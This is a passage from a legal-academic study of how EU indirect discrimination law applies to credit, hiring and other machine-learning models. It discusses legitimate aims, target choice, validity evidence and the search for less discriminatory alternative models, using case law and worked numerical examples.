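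The Court again accepted neutrality as a legitimate aim, but held that the "mere desire" for it does not justify indirect discrimination. The employer must demonstrate a genuine need. Evidence of that need can include the rights and legitimate wishes of customers, such as parents who want carers not to display a religion in front of their children. The Court considered evidence that the employer would suffer adverse consequences without the policy, given the nature of its business, particularly relevant. Preventing conflicts among staff could also be a genuine need. However, a neutrality policy works only if it covers every visible sign, so Müller could not use one to justify a ban on large signs alone. The German courts had to apply these rules to the facts.

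Tobler treats a genuine need as a condition for the aim to be legitimate, whereas the Court called neutrality legitimate in itself and then also required a genuine need. The difference hardly matters in practice, since an employer that cannot show the need loses either way. It is less certain how demanding the requirement is. Tobler cites Mulder's criticism that the Court should have examined whether parents' expectations really make a neutrality policy necessary.

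National law may set a stricter standard than Directive 2000/78. Germany's constitutional case law on religious freedom requires a sufficiently specific risk, such as disturbances at work or a loss of income, and the Court allowed German courts to apply this requirement. An employer whose hiring model disadvantages Muslim applicants may therefore need stronger evidence in Germany than the Directive requires.

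The requirement that an aim be "legitimate" also limits which customers' wishes an employer may rely on. The Court distinguished WABE's situation from *Feryn* (2008), in which an employer's discrimination allegedly came from its customers' discriminatory demands. If an employer trains a hiring model to predict customer ratings, and customers rate staff from an ethnic minority lower out of prejudice, the model will help the employer satisfy that prejudice. The employer may seek to satisfy its customers, but it cannot rely on satisfaction that comes from prejudice.

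### The aims that users of algorithms offer

Lenders can easily show that reducing defaults is a legitimate aim. Sargeant and Magnusson quote a British judgment that "the mortgage market could not survive" unless lenders could protect repayment. They also discuss a case in which Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal ruled against a bank that had refused a man credit for online purchases, but accepted that assessing creditworthiness is a legitimate aim. A bank can usually prove that it needs to reduce defaults by using its own accounts to show its losses from them.

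Fraud control is also a legitimate aim in principle, but in *CHEZ* the Court required the electricity company to prove that the fraud existed and was likely to continue. An online shop that blocks customers because a model flags them as likely fraudsters should expect to produce similar evidence.

The aim of making "better hires" is too vague to assess. A better employee might sell more, make fewer mistakes or stay longer, and a model has to predict one or some combination of these. The employer must also need that quality for the job in question. Zuiderveen Borgesius recounts the American case that gave rise to the concept of indirect discrimination, *Griggs v Duke Power* (1971). The company required a high school diploma and a certain IQ score for some jobs, although neither related directly to the work. Black applicants met these requirements less often because segregated schools had given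 them an inferior education, and the US Supreme Court found the requirements discriminatory. The same objection could be made to an employer that selects warehouse workers using a model trained to find people with high general ability.

Speed can be a genuine need. A customer who wants credit at an online checkout will not wait two days for a loan officer, and the lender can measure how many sales it loses through delay. A bank that receives forty mortgage applications a week will find the need harder to show. A genuine need for speed explains why the lender automates the decision, but not why it uses the years-in-job feature, because a formula without that feature would be just as fast. The same is true of lower administrative costs, unless the less harmful model costs more to build or run.

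### Whether profit is a legitimate aim

A business might instead argue simply that the model makes more money. Zuiderveen Borgesius tests this argument with an imaginary online bookshop that varies its prices by customers' location. The shop does not intend to discriminate, but people in streets where most residents are Roma pay 20% more on average. He also cites a real US tutoring company, Princeton Review, which charged different prices in different areas. Neighbourhoods with many residents of Asian descent paid more, though he presumes the company did not intend this. A firm that tests prices by area and raises them wherever people keep buying can produce such a pattern without knowing who lives there.

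There is a good argument that profit is a legitimate aim. Making a profit is lawful and central to a market economy, and Article 16 of the Charter protects the freedom to conduct a business. The Court relied on that freedom in *Achbita*, where Advocate General Kokott had advised it not to underestimate the freedom's importance. In *Alemo-Herron* (2013), the Court held that the freedom to conduct a business includes freedom of contract, which normally allows a seller to set its own prices.

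On the other side, Zuiderveen Borgesius points out that the Court has never explicitly accepted higher profit as a legitimate aim. The aims it has accepted, such as preventing fraud or presenting a neutral image, are more specific. The rule about public budgets could also apply by analogy, since a company that wants more profit resembles a state that wants to spend less. One could object that human rights law demands more of states than of companies, but the Court has also applied the budget rule to an employer, in *Szpital Kliniczny*, the case about the Polish hospital's allowance for disabled staff. That hospital was public, so the case shows that the rule extends beyond legislation but does not settle the matter for private firms.

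Zuiderveen Borgesius thought that judges could accept or reject the defence of profit. He wrote before *WABE and Müller*, which weakens that defence. A mere desire for more profit is not enough, and a firm now has to show that giving up the practice would have adverse consequences. A bookshop that would lose money under uniform prices might be able to show this. If it would only earn less, it would have to argue that forgoing extra profit is an adverse consequence, and the Court has not said whether it is.

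The more convincing view is that profit alone should not be enough. Nearly everything a business does is meant to make money, so if profit were sufficient, the first step of the test would exclude almost nothing. The Court's reasoning about budgets fits businesses well. The wish for profit may explain why a firm pursues an aim, but the firm still has to say what the aim is. A lender can easily name one, such as avoiding losses from default. The bookshop will struggle, since its only reason for charging people more is that they will pay more.

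### Why accuracy is not an aim

Organisations also defend their models as accurate, which is a claim about the means. A bank's aim in seeking accurate predictions is to lose less money on bad loans, and it has to justify that aim.

If accuracy were the aim, an accurate model would be appropriate by definition. Any less accurate alternative would count as less effective, even if it cost the bank nothing and greatly reduced the disadvantage to women. The test would then consist almost entirely of weighing the competing interests, a step the Court rarely reaches.

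A more accurate model can also serve the bank's real aim less well. Say a bank earns €500 on each loan that a borrower repays and loses €2,000 on each default. It tries two models on the same 1,000 applicants:

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Defaulters approved | 40 | 20 |
| Sound borrowers refused | 60 | 100 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 88% |
| Losses from defaults | €80,000 | €40,000 |
| Earnings lost on sound borrowers | €30,000 | €50,000 |
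| Total cost of errors | €110,000 | €90,000 |

Model Y makes 20 more mistakes than model X but costs the bank €20,000 less, because accuracy gives every mistake the same weight even though some mistakes cost the bank more than others. If Y also refused fewer women, the bank could not justify using X by its higher accuracy.

The bank's threshold should follow from its aim too. Sargeant and Magnusson describe a decision as the choice of the action with the highest expected value, given the probability of each outcome. For an applicant whose probability of default is p, the expected value of a loan to this bank is

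(1 − p) × €500 − p × €2,000

This is positive if p is below 20%, so the bank has a reason to refuse applicants above that threshold. If a default cost the bank only €1,500, the threshold would be 25%. In the earlier lending example, the gap between men and women was much smaller at 25% than at 20%. A lender that overestimates its losses from default therefore refuses people it has no need to refuse, and more of them may be women.

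### From the aim to the target

Sargeant and Magnusson connect the legitimate aim closely to the choice of target. Whether a target is legitimate depends on the decision-maker's purpose and context. They cite *Homer* (2012), in which the UK Supreme Court required the aim to correspond to a real need, much as the Court of Justice did in *Bilka*.

The target a model is trained to predict can be evidence of what the organisation wanted. Developers have to choose a specific target before they can train the model, whereas the organisation's lawyers may describe its aim in general terms after someone complains. If a bank tells a court that it refuses loans to protect applicants from debts they cannot afford, but its documents show that it trained the model to predict revenue per customer, the court has good reason to doubt the explanation.

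Often the organisation cannot measure what it really wants to know and has to use a stand-in. An employer that wants people who will do a job well may train its model on managers' ratings. The stand-in may fit one group worse than another, which is how a badly chosen target becomes a source of biased training. Sargeant and Magnusson measure the mismatch for each person i as

γᵢ = ‖p(ỹᵢ | xᵢ) − p(yᵢ | xᵢ)‖₂

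yᵢ is the outcome that matters, ỹᵢ is the stand-in, and xᵢ is the person's true features. The double bars denote the distance between the two sets of probabilities. They regard the stand-in as inappropriate and possibly discriminatory if the average distance differs between protected groups among people with the same legitimate features.

Suppose equally qualified men and women each have a 70% chance of doing the job well. If the men have a 70% chance of a high rating and the women a 50% chance, γ is zero for the men and about 0.28 for the women, so the measure detects the problem. If managers also overrate the men, giving them a 90% chance of a high rating, the gap in ratings doubles to 40 percentage points. But γ is then about 0.28 for both groups, so the measure no longer detects a problem. It records the size of the mismatch but not its direction, so an employer should also check which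 group the stand-in favours.

### "Will repay" or "will be profitable"

A lender could train its model to predict whether an applicant will repay or how much profit the loan will bring. The model would select different people depending on the target. Someone who borrows €1,000 and repays on time may earn the lender less than it spends on handling the loan, while someone who pays late every month before finally repaying may earn it a good deal in fees.

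Imagine that 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and that 800 in each group would repay. Among these sound borrowers, 200 of the men and 400 of the women want loans too small to be profitable, and all the other sound borrowers would bring a profit. Even if both models predict their targets perfectly, the results are very different:

| Target | Men approved | Women approved |
|---|---|---|
| Will repay | 800 | 800 |
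| Will be profitable | 600 | 400 |

The labels are all correct and men and women do not differ in repayment, so the choice of target creates the whole gap of 20 percentage points. As with the health algorithm, the source of the disparity depends on the aim. It is biased training if the lender wants to avoid defaults, and unequal ground truth if it wants to make a profit.

On Hacker's view, this lender could make its disparity easier to justify just by naming a different aim. The requirement of genuine need limits this, because the lender has to show that the aim it names reflects a real need. The Finnish tribunal accepted that providing credit is a for-profit business, but the aim it approved was assessing creditworthiness, which is much closer to "will repay".

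The lender's best defence of the second target would be that it has a narrower aim, to avoid loans that do not cover their own handling costs. It could prove that need from its accounts. But that aim only requires the lender to compare the expected interest on each loan with the cost of handling it, not to rank applicants by total profit, which would also favour those likely to pay late fees.

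## Appropriate means: whether the model predicts what it is said to predict

Once a lender has shown that it needs to avoid defaults, it must show that its model helps it do this. Tobler describes the standard as high, because a measure that is merely convenient or desirable is not "appropriate and necessary". But courts have sometimes accepted rather weak evidence that a measure works.

### Pursuing the aim consistently

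The organisation must also pursue its aim genuinely, in a consistent and systematic manner. Whether a rule meets this test depends on the aim it is meant to serve. *Petersen* (2010) concerned a German law that stopped dentists from treating patients under the statutory health insurance scheme once they turned 68. One possible aim was to protect patients from dentists whose skills had declined. But older dentists could still treat private patients, and the Court held that a limit with such a broad exception was not essential to protect patients' health. The exception did not make the limit inconsistent if the aim was to share work within the scheme between younger and older dentists.

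The Court also looks at what an organisation does in practice. The day-care company WABE had an information sheet that ruled out crosses, headscarves and kippahs. According to Tobler, the sheet was not sufficient, and the Court relied on the fact that WABE had made an employee take off a cross. Consistency also matters in the Danish public housing case, where the law treats districts with similar social problems differently depending on how many residents have a "non-Western" background.

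Some lawyers think that this requirement makes justification too difficult. Tobler replies that it is also part of the EU's internal market law. Software meets it easily in one respect, because it applies the same formula to everyone, but the people who use the software may not apply its results consistently. For example, a bank might refuse online applicants above the 20% threshold but let branch managers approve customers they know, whatever their score. If those customers default as often as others with the same score, the bank is not pursuing its aim consistently.

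### How much evidence a rough criterion needs

In 1985 the United Kingdom began requiring employees to work for two years, instead of one, before they could claim for unfair dismissal. The government argued that employers were reluctant to recruit because new staff could sue them. Nicole Seymour-Smith, a secretary whose employer had dismissed her after fifteen months, challenged the rule because fewer women than men could meet it.

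In *Regina v Secretary of State for Employment, ex parte Nicole Seymour-Smith* (1999), the European Court of Justice accepted the aim of encouraging recruitment, but held that "mere generalisations" about the rule's capacity to do so were not enough to show that the rule was suitable. The government had to show that it could reasonably consider the rule suitable, but did not have to prove that the rule had created jobs.

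The case then went back to the British courts, where that difference was decisive. The Court of Appeal had asked whether the two-year period was "proved to result" in more jobs, and had found no such proof. In the House of Lords' *Secretary of State For Employment, Ex Parte Seymour Smith and Another* (2000), Lord Nicholls called this test too strict. The government had reports in which small percentages of employers thought employment protection law might discourage recruitment. It had not analysed the likely impact of the change, but Lord Nicholls thought the reports were only just enough.

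A company that has tested its model on thousands of past cases has better evidence than that. But Lord Nicholls was lenient because governments must be able to govern, and that reason does not apply to a bank. Von Ungern-Sternberg even argues that discrimination should be harder for the state to justify than for private firms, because fundamental rights bind the state directly while firms enjoy freedom of contract. The two positions are compatible if the leniency extends only to general legislation. A welfare office that scores claimants is applying a policy rather than making law, and it can check the scores against its own files.

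### Length of service as a stand-in for experience

The Court required less of the employer in *B. F. Cadman v Health & Safety Executive* (2006). Out-Law News reported that the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, paid Cadman's male colleagues up to £9,000 more than her for the same job because they had served longer. The Court held that length of service is generally an appropriate way to reward experience that helps people do their work better. An employer need not prove this for a particular job unless the worker provides evidence that raises "serious doubts". Eurofound, the EU agency for working conditions, adds that an employer with a job evaluation scheme need not show that the individual worker has gained such experience.

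In *Wilson v Health and Safety Executive* (2008), a second woman at the same regulator challenged a pay scale that rewarded service for ten years. She accepted that people in her job improved during their first few years. The employment tribunal thought that five years would have been appropriate, but it took the presumption in *Cadman* to mean that the employer did not have to justify the other five. She won on appeal, and the Court of Appeal dismissed the employer's challenge in *Wilson v Health and Safety Executive* (2009). An employer may therefore have to justify how far it relies on length of service, as well as why it uses it at all.

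The lending formula used earlier raises the same issue, because it takes 0.1 off an applicant's z for each year in the current job, whether that is the second year or the tenth. An applicant with two missed payments has a predicted risk of 29% after five years in the job and just under 20% after ten, so she needs ten years to get the loan if the threshold is 20%. If the lender's records show that time in the job makes no difference after the fifth year, the formula is wrong about everyone it refuses for having only six, seven or eight years. More of them will be women if women change jobs or take breaks more often than men.

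*Cadman* is of limited help to users of machine learning. The Court relied on the common-sense view that length of service matters because people learn by doing a job. Developers often cannot give such a reason for a feature that software picked out of hundreds, so they should expect to need evidence from the start.

### Rules that catch the wrong people

Two cases on direct age discrimination show when the Court finds that a rule does not fit its aim. They are relevant here because the exception for age also requires means that are "appropriate and necessary".

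Seda Kücükdeveci started work at the German company Swedex at 18 and lost her job at 28. German law ignored work before the age of 25 when setting notice periods, so Swedex gave her the notice due after three years instead of ten. The law was meant to make it easier to dismiss young workers, who could supposedly find new jobs more easily. In *Kücükdeveci*, the European Court of Justice (2010) found the law inappropriate for that aim because it applied to everyone who had joined before 25, however old they were at dismissal. XpertHR's *Kücükdeveci v Swedex GmbH & Co Case C-555/07 ECJ*, a case note, mentions a second flaw, which is that the law affected young people who had started work early with little training, but not those who had trained for longer and started later.

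Under the Austrian law in *Hütter* (2009), work experience gained before the age of 18 did not count towards public employees' pay. David Hütter therefore earned less than a colleague who had done the same apprenticeship but was 22 months older. One aim of the law was to help young people with vocational training into work. But Tobler explains that the rule did not single out the young, because it took no account of employees' age at recruitment.

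Nearly every rule catches some people it should not. An age limit for pilots grounds some who could still fly safely, and von Ungern-Sternberg calls the harm to them "generalisation harm". The rules in *Kücükdeveci* and *Hütter* were worse, because they depended on workers' age during earlier employment rather than their age at dismissal or recruitment, respectively. An organisation can measure how many people its model wrongly catches, and a court can ask for the figures.

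### What an accuracy figure has to show

An accuracy figure such as 84% means little by itself. If 80% of applicants repay, a lender that approves everyone is right 80% of the time. A lender that refuses anyone with three or more missed payments might be right 83% of the time. A model that is 84% accurate would then improve on that rule by only one percentage point.

Comparisons of this kind can also show whether a disputed feature helps achieve the aim. The lender can retrain its model without the applicant's years in their current job and test both versions. If losses from default are the same without the feature, it does not serve the aim. If they are slightly higher, the feature contributes something, and the next question is whether it is necessary.

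Overall figures can look good even if the model does not work for one group. Suppose a lender tests its model on 2,000 past borrowers, and that all the labels are correct:

| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowers | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Flagged as likely defaulters | 150 | 200 | 350 |
| Defaults among those flagged | 105 (70%) | 60 (30%) | 165 (47%) |
| Defaults among the rest | 95 (11%) | 240 (30%) | 335 (20%) |

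Across both groups combined, flagged borrowers default more than twice as often as the rest. In B, however, they default exactly as often as the rest, so the lender could do equally well by choosing 200 people at random. This may be because some features predict an outcome better for one group than for another, a possibility that Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2023) mention in *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law*. The lender can justify using this model for A but not for B, even though people in B do default more often than people in A.

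### Why a test can share the fault

Developers usually train the model on some of their records and test it on the rest. This is a good way to find out whether the model has learned patterns that recur in new records, but it cannot show whether the records are right, because both sets come from the same source. Weerts and colleagues make this point about Amazon's recruitment tool. If past hiring decisions misstated how good the candidates were, the tool's agreement with those decisions does not show that it could find good employees.

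Suppose an employer's managers rate all staff as good or poor. The ratings are right for 95% of the men but only 80% of the women, because the managers underrate women. The employer trains a model on these ratings, and in testing its predictions match the ratings 90% of the time for both sexes.

Let a be the share of cases in which the model agrees with the label, and b the share in which the label is right. With only two possible outcomes, the model is right if it agrees with a correct label or disagrees with a wrong one. As long as a and b add up to at least 1, its true accuracy lies between

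a + b − 1 and 1 − |a − b|

This gives a range of 85% to 95% for men and 70% to 90% for women. The lower limit applies if the model repeats every wrong label, and a model that has learned the managers' prejudice will come close to that. A larger test set from the same managers would not narrow either range. The employer has no figure for b, so it would not know that the ranges differ.

Testing whether the model predicts what it is said to predict requires evidence from outside the ratings, such as sales figures or a second assessment by people who do not know whose work they are judging. Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault in the American health algorithm by comparing its scores with patients' illnesses as well as their costs.

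Outside evidence is harder to get about people the organisation has turned away, such as applicants who never got a loan to repay. A lender could get this evidence by approving a small random sample of the applicants its model would refuse, though it would lose money on some of them. Tax authorities can get it more cheaply by auditing returns at random. Von Ungern-Sternberg suggests random audits because they burden all taxpayers equally, and they would also show how much fraud a risk model misses.

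### New populations and later years

Weerts and colleagues give two further reasons why a good test result may not hold in use. An organisation may apply the model in circumstances that differ from those of its training data, or the circumstances may change over time, which computer scientists call concept drift. If a Portuguese bank buys a model tested on German borrowers, the model may predict less well for the bank's own customers. The bank should therefore repeat the test on them, separately for each group that it has data on.

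Drift can affect even a model that an organisation built for itself. A short time in the current job may predict default in a recession, when firms dismiss their newest staff first, but be a much weaker predictor when jobs are easy to find. A lender that trained its model during a recession would keep refusing people for a reason that no longer applied.

In *Seymour-Smith*, the European Court of Justice held that a measure must comply with EU law at all relevant times, including when it is applied to an individual, and that courts may consider statistics from after its adoption. In the House of Lords, Lord Nicholls concluded that a lawful measure can become unlawful if it turns out not to work. A government must therefore monitor a measure that disadvantages women, and the greater the disparity, the more diligently it must do so.

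Nobody had shown that the two-year rule had increased employment by 1991, but Lord Nicholls thought six years was not too long for a government to wait for results and then act. A lender could not expect nearly as much time, because it sees every month who has paid and can change a threshold in an afternoon.

### Proposals for a standard of validity

None of these cases settles how well a model must predict. Von Ungern-Sternberg argues that the justification test already sets a minimum standard, because profiling, by which she means the automated prediction of people's characteristics, is suitable only if it produces valid statements of probability. Other scholars have called for a general right to reasonable inferences. She thinks people already have this right where profiling leads to discrimination, because the organisation must then justify its method as well as its decision.

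She finds templates for a more explicit standard in existing laws. When she wrote, German data protection law required credit and similar scores to be based on data that were demonstrably essential to the calculation, under a "scientifically recognised" statistical procedure. German equal treatment law has a similar rule for insurers that vary premiums by age or disability. EU law on air passenger data requires authorities to review their profiling criteria regularly. She also suggests that some decisions might require a causal model because correlations are not enough.

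Her approach needs no new legislation, but she leaves lawyers to define the minimum level of validity. A recognised procedure is also not enough. Logistic regression is a well-recognised statistical method, but it will reproduce wrong labels in the training data. The EU's AI Act goes further. Once its duties for high-risk systems apply, developers of many hiring and credit models will have to use data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. They will also have to state how accurate their systems are, which will give courts a figure to start from.

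Capellà Ricart (2024), in *Discriminación algorítmica*, doubts that the distinction between direct and indirect discrimination works for algorithms. She would instead ask whether a system is accurate enough for every group, including combined groups such as African American women over sixty. The law might, for example, allow an error rate of at most 1%, or require 95% accuracy. Systems would undergo checks before use and periodically afterwards, with independent third parties carrying out the later ones. A system that failed, or was too opaque for anyone to establish its error rates, would count as discriminatory.

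This would work well for face recognition, where one can usually find out who is in the picture. Capellà Ricart cites research by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru on three commercial systems that classified faces by gender. The systems misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Any sensible threshold would exclude a system with such a gap.

A 95% accuracy standard would work badly for predictions of what people will do. If every loan applicant has a 20% chance of default, even a lender that knows this exactly will be wrong about a fifth of them, so the standard would rule out its model. When the outcome is rare, the standard is too easy to meet. If 1% of benefit claimants in each group commit fraud, a program that never flags anyone is 99% accurate for every group.

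Error rates are also hard to establish for small groups. Even if a system makes no mistakes, it must be tested on about 300 people from a group to rule out an error rate above 1% with 95% confidence. Few employers have records on 300 African American women over sixty. Capellà Ricart warns that accuracy alone does not make a system acceptable, since mass surveillance can work without errors and still reproduce discrimination.

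A fixed percentage is therefore the wrong standard for lending or hiring. A better standard would require the model to predict the real outcome clearly better than a simple rule does, in each group large enough to test.

### Whether any real correlation is enough

Some scholars expect this step to make little difference. Weerts and colleagues quote Pablo Martínez-Ramil, who argued in 2022 that indirect discrimination by machine-learning systems will pass the Court's proportionality test in most scenarios. They also consider it possible that a court would accept a model's accuracy on a test set as justification. A good argument for this view is that machine learning is a search for correlations, so a model that has passed a fair test has found some. The British government also won *Seymour-Smith* with little more than an opinion survey.

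As critics often object, software with enough data will find correlations that mean nothing, but developers can easily filter out most of them by checking them again on new data. If a developer checks 1,000 irrelevant features at the usual 5% level of significance, about 50 will seem to predict the outcome by chance. Only two or three of those 50 would pass the same check on new data.

A better objection is that a real correlation can still be too loose to justify a decision. In *Kalliri* (2017), Greece required both men and women to be at least 1.70 metres tall to enter its police academy, arguing that officers needed physical strength. Taller people are stronger on average, but the Court doubted that the rule was justified, because some police work needs little strength and a shorter person may well be fit for the rest. An employer whose model relies on a loose correlation between a feature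 and job performance is open to the same criticism.

A model's output may also correlate with something other than what the model is said to predict. The CV screener that favoured people called Jared had presumably found a real pattern in its data. If managers had rated Jareds highly because they liked people of that background, the pattern would appear in every test set drawn from their ratings. Martínez-Ramil's prediction is therefore plausible for models with sound labels and a suitable target, but too optimistic for other models.

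### How each source of disparity fares

Biased training weakens the claim that a model is appropriate, but does not always defeat it. A model trained on faulty labels may still refuse many people who would default. In the earlier lender example, the model refuses every real defaulter in group B, along with 100 sound borrowers. The lender can fairly say that this model reduces its losses.

*Kücükdeveci* suggests that this may not be enough. The German rule made it easier to dismiss some young workers, but the Court rejected it because it applied equally to workers who were no longer young. Similarly, refusing the 100 sound borrowers does nothing to prevent defaults. A claimant who challenges the whole scoring routine may lose at this step, since the routine predicts default. She has a better chance if she can challenge the faulty records or the feature through which they affect her, because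 the lender would then have to show what that part of the model contributes. If the fault is small, a court might well accept the model as appropriate and ask at the next step why the lender did not correct the fault.

The type of fault also matters. A wrong target is the most damaging, because the model may then be good at predicting something the organisation has no legitimate reason to predict. An unrepresentative sample may leave the model appropriate for the majority but useless for a minority. A missing feature is easier to defend. A car insurer that uses age but not driving style still predicts accidents, though less well than it could.

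A model is usually still an appropriate means when the groups really do differ in the outcome it predicts (unequal ground truth). If the labels are right and the model predicts repayment within each group, it does what the lender says it does, and refusing one group more often does not make it less able to prevent defaults. Nor do unequal false-positive rates that result only from different base rates. The lender can still fail to show that the model is appropriate if the difference between the groups has since disappeared, or if it makes exceptions for favoured customers who are just as likely to default.

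## Necessary means: retraining, other models and adjusted scores

Even a model that predicts defaults well is necessary only if the lender had no equally effective measure available that would have disadvantaged the protected group less. In *Kalliri*, which concerned a height requirement for Greek police recruits, the Court pointed out that Greece could test candidates' physical ability instead. In *CHEZ*, it noted evidence that other Bulgarian electricity companies had moved their meters back to normal height and fought tampering by other methods. A bank can expect similar questions about how its competitors lend.

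A lender whose model disadvantages women could correct the training data or target variable, choose another model that performs as well, have staff review difficult cases, or stop using models. It could also adjust the scores afterwards, which raises separate legal problems.

### How much loss "equally effective" allows

Taken literally, "equally effective" allows no loss at all. The Court came close to this reading in *Achbita*, where it asked whether G4S could have offered the receptionist a post out of customers' sight without taking on an additional burden. But a public authority cannot rely on saving money as an aim, so it can hardly reject a fairer measure only because it costs a little more. The Court has not yet said how much accuracy a private company must give up for a fairer measure.

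American law addresses cost in more detail. Under its doctrine of disparate impact, which resembles indirect discrimination, a practice can be unlawful if a less discriminatory alternative would serve the business's needs. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) cites *Robinson v Lorillard*, in which a federal appeals court held that avoiding some extra administrative expense does not justify discrimination. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau went further when it investigated the finance arms of Honda and Toyota, which let car dealers add to customers' interest rates. It named three alternative policies, all of which would have reduced the lenders' revenue. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) notes that the US housing department said in 2020 that firms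 need not accept "materially greater costs", but said in 2023 that some added cost does not rule out an alternative.

Even on the strictest reading, a loss of accuracy counts only if it is more than chance. Suppose two models disagree on 100 of the 2,000 cases in a lender's test set, and the first gets 55 of those right and the second 45. The first is half a percentage point more accurate on the test set, but two equally good models would split at least that unevenly more than a third of the time, so the lender has no good evidence that the second model is less effective.

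The American online lender Upstart and its independent monitor disagreed about whether a model with smaller racial disparities was accurate enough to adopt. According to Black and colleagues, the monitor found that Upstart's model approved significantly fewer Black applicants than white applicants. The monitor tried every subset of the model's features, varied the training settings, and found several models with smaller disparities whose performance fell within the margin of error of Upstart's own measure. Upstart replied that the monitor's alternative would unacceptably compromise accuracy, and declined to adopt its approach. The monitor's margin-of-error standard is reasonable if the test set is large. With a small test set, the margin is so wide that a clearly worse model can fit inside it, so a court should ask how many cases the comparison used.

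As with models X and Y earlier, a bank that wants to limit its losses should compare the alternatives by their losses in euros, not by their accuracy.

### Repairing the labels, the sample or the target

If a disparity comes from biased training, the obvious alternative is a model trained without that bias. Such a model usually predicts better, so the organisation can object only to the cost of the repair. Hacker and colleagues argue that decision-makers must bear reasonable costs to avoid biased training. Wrong records and badly chosen prediction targets originate inside the firm, so this duty fits well with *Bilka*, where the Court refused to make employers compensate for disadvantages that originate elsewhere.

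EU law does not define "reasonable". For the United States, Black and colleagues propose that firms should at least make any investment that reduces a disparity and pays for itself. Checking records would easily pay for itself in case 1, where the lender wrongly recorded 100 sound borrowers in group B as defaulters. If each check costs €40 and each sound loan earns €500, the lender would spend €12,000 checking all 300 of B's recorded defaults and earn €50,000 by lending to 100 more such borrowers in the next round. A lender unaware of the errors could discover them by checking 30 of the records at random, which would cost €1,200 and turn up about ten mistakes.

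Other repairs are harder. An employer whose managers underrate women cannot easily reassess thousands of employees rated in the past, some of whom have left. It can collect better ratings from now on and rely less on the model until it has enough of them.

A sample with too few members of one group is sometimes easy to improve. *The Neutrality Fallacy* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2024) discusses oversampling, in which developers make a small group count for more during training, for example by repeating its records. In the earlier training set of 9,500 people from one group and 500 from another, a model that was wrong about a fifth of the small group was still 99% accurate. If each of the 500 records counts 19 times, the same mistakes lower the accuracy being maximised by ten percentage points instead of one, so training puts much more weight on correcting them. Oversampling can distort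 predicted risks if the groups' base rates differ. It also adds no new information, so more records from the small group are better if the organisation can get them.

Changing what a model predicts can cost almost nothing, because the organisation may already hold the data. Black and colleagues describe models trained on American tax data, where predicting how much money an audit would recover, instead of whether there was fraud, reduced the disparate impact. But an alternative has to serve the same aim. Revenue is a natural aim for a tax authority, whereas a welfare office that made the same change would replace its aim of making correct payments with one it may not be allowed to pursue.

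Deleting the proxy often works poorly, according to Weerts and colleagues, because the software may reconstruct the same pattern from other features and because the deleted feature may have carried useful information. For example, a lender that stops using years in the current job could find that its model now relies on gaps in salary payments, which would disadvantage mostly the same women.

### Equally accurate models with different disparities

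An organisation may also be able to reduce a disparity without repairing anything, by choosing a different model. Here are two models for 1,000 men and 1,000 women, of whom 800 in each group would repay:

| | Model P: men | Model P: women | Model Q: men | Model Q: women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound borrowers refused | 50 | 120 | 80 | 90 |
| Defaulters approved | 100 | 30 | 75 | 55 |
| Total approved | 850 | 710 | 795 | 765 |

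Models P and Q each refuse 170 sound borrowers and approve 130 defaulters, so both are 85% accurate. If loans to men and women are of similar size, the two models' errors also cost the lender the same. But the gap between men's and women's approval rates is 14 percentage points under P and 3 under Q. A lender that could use Q therefore cannot justify P as necessary.

Computer scientists call this model multiplicity. It arises because models can make the same number of mistakes but about different people, and because training involves chance, such as the order in which the software reads the records. Developers can train many models, discard those that perform too badly, and pick the remaining model with the smallest disparity. *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), a study of how American fair-lending programmes work in practice, found that some teams train thousands of candidates and choose the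 fairest whose performance is within 1–2% of the best. Others search much less, and participants complained that regulators had given them no precise guidance. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) uses mortgage lending to argue that developers should compare different families of model as well as variants of one.

Definitions of a less discriminatory algorithm vary. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) proposes a statistical test for whether one exists, and requires the alternative to be at least as accurate for each group. Model Q would fail that condition because it makes 155 mistakes about men, while Model P makes 150. EU law has no such condition, but the alternative must serve the aim equally well, which Q does.

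Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, measured how much a simple search for a less discriminatory model achieves. Like most of this research, their work was written for US law. They trained 10,000 models of each kind on random samples of the same data. They then sampled up to 100 of these models at a time, chose the one with the smallest gap in selection rates, and tested it on new data, repeating this 2,000 times. On the Adult dataset, where the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, the search reduced the gap by 4.5 percentage points for decision trees, with no statistically significant loss of performance. For logistic regression, it reduced the gap by 1.7 points, but performance fell. For random forests, which combine many decision trees, it reduced the gap by about one point and slightly improved predictions. On a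 smaller German credit dataset, which had little disparity to begin with, the search made no significant difference.

These gains are modest. A one-point reduction would leave most of a fifteen-point gap in place, and a court may doubt that it matters. But Laufer and colleagues only repeated the same training with different samples or random starting points. Upstart's monitor also varied the features, which leaves more room for improvement.

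### What a lender can say against searching

A lender whose groups really differ may argue that fairness must cost accuracy. Laufer and colleagues show that this is true only of very accurate models. They define a model's utility as

U = TPR − λ × FPR

In lending, TPR is the share of sound borrowers whom the lender approves, FPR is the share of would-be defaulters whom it approves, and λ is the weight it gives to the second kind of outcome. (Here a "positive" is someone who would repay, whereas in Chouldechova's equation it was a predicted defaulter.) Some set of decisions with equal approval rates and at least the same utility exists if, and only if, the model's utility is no higher than

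U* = 1 − min[n₁/n₊, λn₂/n₋] × (BR₁ − BR₂)

n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups, n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of people who would and would not repay, and BR₁ and BR₂ are the shares who would repay, with group 1 having the higher share. In case 2, 800 of 1,000 people in A and 700 of 1,000 in B would repay. With λ set at one third, utility ranks models exactly as accuracy does, and U* is about 0.93, which corresponds to an accuracy of 95%.

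So if the lender's model is right about 85% of applicants, the difference in repayment does not by itself make unequal approval unavoidable. This rebuts the general argument but does not give the claimant an alternative, because the theorem covers every possible set of decisions, including ones a lender could make only if it already knew who would repay. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonable model with equal approval rates may be hard to find or may not exist.

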